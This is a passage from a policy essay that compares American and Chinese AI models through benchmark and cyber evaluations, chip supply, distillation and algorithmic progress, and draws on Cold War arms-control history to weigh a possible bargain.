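| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 98 |

Chinese and American models score about the same in contest mathematics, but all five are so close to full marks that the test could hardly show a gap. The gaps are large in cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and the private software test. The same pattern appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93 percent to 92, and trailed it on a cybersecurity test, 40 to 74. A single capability score averages these fields, so "eight months" may be too long for mathematics and too short for some kinds of software work.

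CAISI converted points into months by comparing release dates. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The American frontier had climbed about 460 points over those months, a little more than 50 a month. At that pace, CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 28 points either way, is only about half a month, so statistical noise cannot explain why other people's estimates were so different.

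Two months later, CAISI reported a smaller gap, of six months rather than eight. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and in cybersecurity with Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The gap shrank partly because Z.ai's model was better than DeepSeek's and partly because the tests had changed. The later assessment lists no scores for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points.

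### Gaps in percent

According to Fortune (2026), Stanford's AI Index reported that the leading American model in March 2026, Opus 4.6, was only 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of China's Dola-Seed 2.0 on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the stronger model about 56 times in 100. The gap had narrowed considerably since May 2023, when the American lead was more than 300 points, which means that people preferred the stronger model about 85 times in 100.

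The percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If the site subtracted 1,000 from every score, the gap would become about 9 percent, even though people's preferences between the models hadn't changed. Arena also measures which answer people like, and a visitor with an everyday question may not notice that only one of the models could carry out a long programming job.

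Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure had fallen to about 3 percent by October. Converting this percentage to months requires knowing how fast American models' scores are rising. If they rise 1 percent a month, a 3 percent gap is three months, and if they rise half a percent a month, it is six.

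### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

Estimates of the gap vary more for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, than for any other model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old, so Moonshot's own results imply a gap of weeks.

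scaling01 measured it in two other ways. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of about 155.5 and fell between American models from February and March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines gave six months. The same model on the same day was thus six weeks behind or six months behind, depending on the index.

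To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 took Mythos Preview as the American frontier and estimated its score at 161, since Anthropic publishes only its own version of the index. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept improving at their recent rates, they would reach that score in the last days of December 2026, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview launched. The uncertainty range for this gap is 6.6 to 12.5 months, and the trend for Chinese models as a group gives a gap of 11 months. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview, so on the first projection Moonshot was then a little over five months from matching it.

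Government testers found a much wider gap in cybersecurity. A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the strongest American models. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
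| Attempts that completed all 32 steps, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 |

The testers did not convert these results into a lag in months. They ran only a few tests and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark, so that score is less certain than the others.

The results look inconsistent with UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published at about the same time. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well on 70 short cyber tasks as American models from only four or five months earlier. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

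Both findings can be true because the second is a backward-looking gap. GLM-5.2 matched American models released between November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had recorded. A backward-looking gap does not include jumps that the follower has yet to make. The institute warned that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, so the tests do not support treating "four to seven months" as a forecast of when China will have its own Mythos Preview.

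### Estimates from October to December 2026

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. StanislavKrym, commenting on LessWrong in November under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), reported that Epoch AI had given it 162 points. The first American model to exceed that score was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, which makes the gap six months. The score does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Mythos Preview, to which scaling01 assigned 161 points in July, because Epoch AI seems to have refitted its scale in the meantime. GPT-5.5 Pro had only 159 points in May but more than 162 by November.

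Other recent estimates come with less explanation. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months, about one generation of models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months in a report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. The gap may have begun to widen, since new American chip rules and defenses against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) were delaying Chinese releases in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

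| Source | Chinese models | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best on each day | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average; 4 to 14 |
| Fortune, on Stanford's index | Dola-Seed 2.0 | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months; 4 in cybersecurity |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
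| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months backward; 8.6 to 8.8 forward |
| China Daily, on Bloomberg Intelligence | The best available | October 2026 | About 3 percent |
| StanislavKrym on Epoch AI's index, replying to Abu Baker | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 6 months |

### Disputes over the tests

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, a gap six months shorter than CAISI's estimate. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests, and V4 Pro did worst on three that DeepSeek had left out: the cybersecurity test, the private software test, and an abstract reasoning test whose questions are not public.

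Outsiders cannot check results on private tests, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench. But developers can train their models to do well on public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, and thinks its own estimates therefore understate the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven percentage points on the public software test and by 34 on the private one. Overfitting to public tests would produce that pattern, but so would a harder private test. V4 Pro also did badly on the cybersecurity test, which is public.

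CAISI says it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek and Moonshot chose which results to publish, and scaling01 points out that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks involve images or agents, while none covers cybersecurity, biology or long documents. Committing in advance prevents a tester from dropping inconvenient results, but the tester can still choose, in good faith or otherwise, the kinds of task at which American models were already known to excel.

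CAISI also belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, which is a reason not to take its figure on trust alone. In NIST's September 2025 press release on an earlier CAISI study, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The release also describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

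There are reasons to think CAISI's estimate is roughly right anyway. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavorable to American companies. Epoch AI, which is not part of the government, found gaps of similar size. Even China Daily's article quotes Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, as saying that Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools, much the same areas where CAISI found its largest gaps. It is also unclear which way any bias would run, since officials who want tighter export controls may prefer to tell Congress that China is close behind.

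A more technical complaint is that token limits could stop a model that reasons at length before it finishes a task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed a weighted count of one million per task on its cybersecurity and private software tests, and half as many on the public software test. UK AISI checked for this problem by raising its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

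The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts, however. UK AISI estimated that, on tasks both models solved reliably, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and the American model it matched cost $12.50. For the price of one attempt by the American model, a user could run DeepSeek's about 45 times. The extra attempts would help only on tasks that DeepSeek's model sometimes solves. The institute also concedes that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

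### Models that American companies have not released

All these estimates compare models that testers can access. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from it, came out in June. American models can therefore be dated as reaching roughly this level in February, April or June, and the choice changes a forward-looking estimate by more than three months.

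The backward-looking gap is less sensitive to whether Mythos Preview is included. Kimi K3 was nowhere near that model's level, so the date on which American developers had passed Kimi K3's level stays the same either way. How long companies normally hold a finished model before releasing it does matter. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, comparing release dates makes the gap look two months too short, but if both wait equally long, the delays cancel. Nobody outside the companies knows the figures, though scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States adds about a month.

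In July scaling01 went further and argued that Chinese developers appeared to be catching up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much larger models while the legal position was uncertain. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily test it, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as a second reason its figures may be too low.

### What the figures mean for a bargain

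The United States was ahead throughout 2026 on every general measure described here, although China Daily cites Stanford as saying that the two countries' models had traded places at the top of some rankings since early 2025. The first condition for a leader's offer, a known lead, therefore more or less holds. But the lead in AI is easier to dispute than the one in 1945, which a single explosion settled, because a government could cite a respectable index on which the American lead was about to disappear.

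Whether the two countries are near parity also depends on the index. On scaling01's projections, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027. That is well before talks starting now would end if they took thirty months, as SALT I did. On Epoch AI's index, however, the trend lines never cross.

The disagreement is large enough to decide whether an offer is worth making. In the earlier example, the leader's restraint was worth eight units to the follower when the lead was eight months, and the limits took away five, which left three to bargain over. But that example should use the forward-looking gap, counted from the day of the offer, because the leader's restraint is worth something only until the follower catches up. On the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01's projections put Mythos Preview's level between five and eight months away, which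 leaves between almost nothing and just under three units. If Chinese officials believe Zhang's estimate of two to three months, they would expect to lose by accepting. The two governments could fail to agree even if both were sincere, because each believed its own experts.

Joint testing could narrow that difference, and the British and American institutes needed only a week to produce preliminary results on Kimi K3. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. But Chinese testers currently have no such access to Mythos Preview. If the leading country wanted something in return for restraint, it might first have to prove how far ahead it was, which could mean showing its rival an unreleased model.

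None of these figures measures what would happen if the United States slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that this is what matters, and separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it derives from the United States, for example by distillation. If much of China's progress is derived, Chinese developers would slow down once the United States stopped, as the follower does in Gan's model. If most of it is homegrown, each month of an American pause would shorten the lead by almost a month. In either case, a lead of around six months would survive the one-month slowdown that Abu Baker thinks American companies could tolerate.

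A gap in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and considers it more important than a few months of research. More chips allow more experiments at once and more AI workers across the economy. If Parrack is right, the United States could give up several months of its lead in models and still be well ahead, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask about chips first.

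## What DeepSeek and its successors showed about the direction of the gap

The United States has little time to make an offer if China is about to catch up, but can wait, and may get better terms, if China is falling behind. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent in the excitement that followed, and people have argued since then about whether China is catching up or falling behind.

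### What R1 showed

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released a month earlier and said it had trained for about $6 million. V3 had learned mainly by predicting text. To make R1, DeepSeek added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the same month, argued that V3 was the real achievement because its engineers had found new ways to train and run a large model cheaply. He thought R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, previewed the previous September. Repeating it was cheap because every company was still spending very little on reinforcement learning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this to change quickly once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

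He also argued that V3's training cost was unremarkable. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat worse than the American models of a year before, a gap equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models, even without a breakthrough. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Unless Sonnet cost more than $48 million, DeepSeek's $6 million was above the trend.

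The $6 million also covered only one training run. Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was a third to a half of what a major American AI company had.

R1 therefore showed that a well-equipped Chinese company could reproduce a new American technique in about four months, not that anyone could reach the frontier for a few million dollars. Amodei conceded that, for the first time, the company that demonstrated the expected fall in costs was Chinese.

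Amodei ran a competitor to DeepSeek and had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier, so he was not a neutral judge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether he was deliberately underemphasizing R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. If they were right, DeepSeek was doing more than copying. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected to his politics, summarizing his case as a preference for all-powerful AI to be American-owned rather than Chinese-owned.

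### What later models did to the lessons of R1

Many people concluded from R1 that export controls had failed. Amodei replied that the controls were meant to deny China the millions of chips that he thought the most powerful AI would require in 2026 or 2027, not to keep out a few tens of thousands. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI at first, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one. If China could get them, both countries would have it, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

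More chips have got past the controls than he expected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies that China had some two million in all, though many companies share them.

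But the controls also slowed Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next-generation model. DeepSeek did not preview V4 until April 2026, fifteen months after R1, and V4 still trailed the American frontier, as did Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Those who thought the controls were taking effect slowly expected the chip shortage to hurt China more over time. Amodei predicted that the chip gap would grow greatly with the next generation of data centers, and that few companies would be able to make good reasoning models once reinforcement learning became expensive. The chip gap did grow, but by the summer of 2026 at least three Chinese companies had models within months of the American frontier, so the second prediction has not come true so far. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*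 (2025) made the opposite forecast, that China would match American models by the end of 2025, and that did not happen either.

After R1, people also came to believe that efficiency gains reach everyone, because DeepSeek published its methods. Amodei agreed but thought this would help the side with more chips. He expected American companies to use the same methods in training runs costing billions, and to spend the savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips. Later releases fit both claims. V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most of CAISI's tests, while American companies stayed ahead with larger models.

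The later releases most clearly confirmed the lesson about open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and published a joint report in November 2026. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models without having paid the developers. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

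Dangerous abilities spread in the same way. The committees cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and judged it too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month margin in cybersecurity.

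However, having a model doesn't enable someone to make the next one. A DoorDash engineer who downloads Qwen gets none of Alibaba's chips or training data. Open weights therefore help users in every country more than they help any government keep up in AI development. China may also become less open with its models. The committees mention new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

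### Chips

The clearest American advantage is in chips, but its size depends on what people count. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

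| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022, United States and China | About 7 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | About 14 to 1 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | About 25 to 1 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2028, if Huawei gets no foreign memory chips | About 100 to 1 |

The advantage is smallest for installed compute because China's stock includes many foreign chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. New Chinese chips are much scarcer. Somala and Bye (2026) calculated the 2026 ratio in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the computing power of each chip. The 2028 forecast depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and to get nine times as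 much computing out of each gigabyte, which together give Nvidia roughly a hundredfold advantage.

Huawei cannot meet demand for its AI chips at home, and it shelved plans to sell them worldwide in September (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Chinese companies are nevertheless learning to use the chips they have. DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026. That is an advance, since SemiAnalysis had described most of DeepSeek's output as still coming from Western chips. But answering users' questions is easier than training a new model. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical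 plausibility of that claim as an open question.

Some people think the controls caused this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links them to a shift toward Chinese chips and models that need less computing. That may well be true over a decade, but based on Epoch AI's forecasts, the shift will not make up for the missing chips before 2028.

Washington could shrink the US advantage much faster by exporting chips than Huawei could by making them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

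### Algorithms

A country with a ninth of the other's chips would trail by far more than six months if chips were all that mattered. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concluded that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives figures on how well each generation of Anthropic's models predicts text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

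China has enough computing power for training runs of that size. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If Horinger's chips averaged 40 percent of that, the whole site could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Chip controls therefore cannot stop Chinese developers from making a model comparable to most of the 2026 Claude models if they know how to train one.

Finding better methods takes chips, though. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) likewise models part of the progress in algorithms as a result of investment in compute. This reconciles Kaplan's account with Amodei's demand for millions of chips. The leader uses most of its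 chips to find out what works, and the follower can skip many of the failures.

Researchers disagree about how much less compute a follower needs than a leader. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked instead at the model that used the least compute to match each capability level others had already reached, and found that this compute falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The next table converts these rates into lags. It assumes that the follower's training runs are smaller than the leader's in proportion to its chip supply, and that the follower matches a model as soon as better methods make up for the smaller runs.

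| Leader's advantage in chips | Costs fall 3 times a year | 6 times | 16 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 24 months | 15 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 25 to 1 | 35 months | 22 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 100 to 1 | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

At Parrack's figure of a 9:1 advantage, a lag of six to eight months fits only the faster rates, which supports the lesson that followers need fewer resources to copy than leaders need to invent. The table also shows that chips are a weak tool for lengthening a lead, since raising the advantage from 9:1 to 100:1 only about doubles the lag. The lead of 18 to 24 months that McGuire hopes for would need something close to the bottom row, unless costs fall more slowly than MIRI thinks.

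A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of computing. Because those two models used computing inefficiently, later ones could match them with much less. Without them, the commenter expected a figure close to earlier estimates. At sixfold a year, China should be 15 months behind, so something else would have to explain why the gap is smaller. Chinese companies may be putting a larger share of their chips into a few big training runs, or getting help from American models.

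Some improvements also favor the side with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its example, which uses made-up numbers, one such method saves 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A company that could do only small runs might read about such a method and see no reason to adopt it.

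### Distillation

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's published methods and public text collections. Better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the proportions may differ for frontier models. But if data matters that much, a company that collects millions of answers from a rival's stronger model obtains one of that rival's most valuable assets.

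The House committees say Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. They attribute much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities taken from American models, and say major developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. The committees drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

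Outsiders cannot check the classified part. Even proof that a company collected a rival's outputs would not show how much of its progress came from them. The committees' claim about "much" of that progress is therefore harder to establish than the claim about fraudulent accounts.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also said it was willing to hold constructive talks on AI on the basis of equality.

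Distillation keeps a follower close but behind, because the stronger model has to exist before anyone can copy it. It also requires access, so when Anthropic holds back a model like Mythos Preview, Chinese companies have no public version to learn from. If copying explains most of their progress, they should slow down as American companies close suspicious accounts and keep their best models private. The release delays in November fit that prediction, but new American chip rules were causing trouble at the same time, so it is unclear whether reduced access or the chip rules mattered more.

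### AI that speeds up AI research

In November 2026, the independent research group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

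Whether this helps the side with more chips depends on what holds research back. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers with AI assistants have more ideas to test and so need more computing to test them. Counting that extra computing separately reduces AI's own share of the speed-up to less than half. Tadepalli uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

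progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose two countries have equally good researchers, but one has nine times as many chips for experiments. By this formula, that country makes progress about 2.7 times as fast. If AI systems did all the research, they would run on chips too, so the country with nine times the chips would also have nine times the researchers, and it would make progress nine times as fast.

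The formula leaves out copying, which would help the follower, and any difference in the quality of the AI researchers, which would help the leader. METR also studied a single American company, so its findings cannot show how much Chinese developers have sped up. Even so, automated research is the best reason to think chips will matter more to the model gap than they have since R1, and it would also bring back the commitment problem.

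### A closing gap in July, a widening one in November

In the summer of 2026, most of the news was about China catching up. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, and Z.ai and Alibaba announced stronger models within weeks. In mid-September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By then, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth because American companies had released newer models.

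In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that China could fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed blamed export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and the crackdown on distillation.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the summer reports followed a burst of Chinese releases, when the measured gap is always at its smallest, while the November warning came during a lull. A nine-month lag would be well within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The evidence from R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro fits a gap that fluctuates around six or seven months better than it fits a steady trend in either direction.

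If the gap is steady, an offer keeps its value, so there is less reason to hurry. The case for widening the lead before making an offer is also weaker, since the lead in models has not grown noticeably after four years of chip controls.

The gap might be longer if we count American companies' unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan gave Anthropic's best internal model in November a score of 186.3 on the company's own capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That 6.9-point difference is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5, released in June, and Fable 5.1, released in August. If Chinese companies have no similar unreleased models, the real gap is perhaps three months longer than the public one.

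Forecasts for the next decade are more favorable to China. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects China to remain well behind in compute through 2027 but gives it a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then China may have learned to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip circuits, and the United States may be running short of electricity.

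### Chips and uranium ore

The American chip controls resemble the wartime attempt to corner the world's uranium ore, which also depended on the rival's own supply being inferior and expensive. That attempt did not prevent a Soviet bomb. China's government can pay for domestic chips that no private customer would choose, and Chinese companies have smuggled in better ones.

Unlike the ore policy, the chip controls can hold China back even when they only partly work. An atomic project needed so little ore that a policy denying the Soviet Union nine-tenths of the world's supply could still fail completely. AI has no such threshold, so a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American company's chips can train a good model but runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so China has to keep replacing those it smuggles in.

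Their weakness is that the number of chips needed for a given result keeps falling, by a factor of six each year at the rate Epoch AI found. Nobody in 1945 expected the amount of uranium needed for a bomb to fall that fast. At this rate, a training run that would fill Colossus 2 today would fit into Horinger in about eighteen months, even if Huawei added no chips.

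## Whether states accept limits when they are behind or level

In late 2026 American negotiators would be dealing with a country close behind in AI models and far behind in chips. Governments have bargained over weapons from both positions, and the few cases allow a rough check on whether a narrow gap makes states more or less likely to accept limits.

### The Soviet answer to Baruch

The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb when Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, the United States would disarm only after controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. His convention would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks within three months of ratification. Governments would consider how to enforce it only after that, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The great powers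 would keep their veto.

Only the United States had stocks of atomic weapons, so Gromyko was asking it to give up its whole advantage in return for a promise nobody could yet check. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it was meant to obscure the basic issue of inspection.

The Soviet position on inspection did change that autumn. Historian David Holloway's Wilson Center article *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through Stalin's cables. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In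 December a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that included most of Molotov's wording. Later that month the Soviet Union and Poland abstained on Baruch's plan, while the other ten members of the commission voted for it.

Stalin gave up little by making these concessions on paper, because he was building a bomb throughout. *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 2008) uses interviews with participants and newly opened archives to trace how the American monopoly affected Soviet policy. In a summary of that research, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) says Soviet leaders were slow to grasp the weapon's importance before Hiroshima, even though their spy Klaus Fuchs had told them a test was coming. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to ask for whatever he liked.

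Stalin ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson signed his memorandum. This weakens the argument that Stimson's direct approach would have worked where Baruch's failed, since Stimson also wanted the Soviets to stop. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko's memory may be less reliable after so long, and he had argued the Soviet case himself, but the date of Stalin's order supports him.

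Stalin had another reason to refuse besides being behind. In an interview, Holloway argues that Stalin saw Hiroshima partly as an attempt to make the Soviet Union more compliant in the postwar settlement, and responded by showing that he would not yield to pressure. Stimson had feared this reaction. A state that was behind but felt less threatened might have answered differently, and we cannot tell from the events of 1946 how much of the refusal came from the gap and how much from the way Washington had used it.

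### China and the two larger arsenals

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 but has never accepted a numerical limit on them. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that China has around 620 warheads. The United States and Russia together hold 83 percent of the 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles, or about 4,000 each, roughly six and a half times as many as China.

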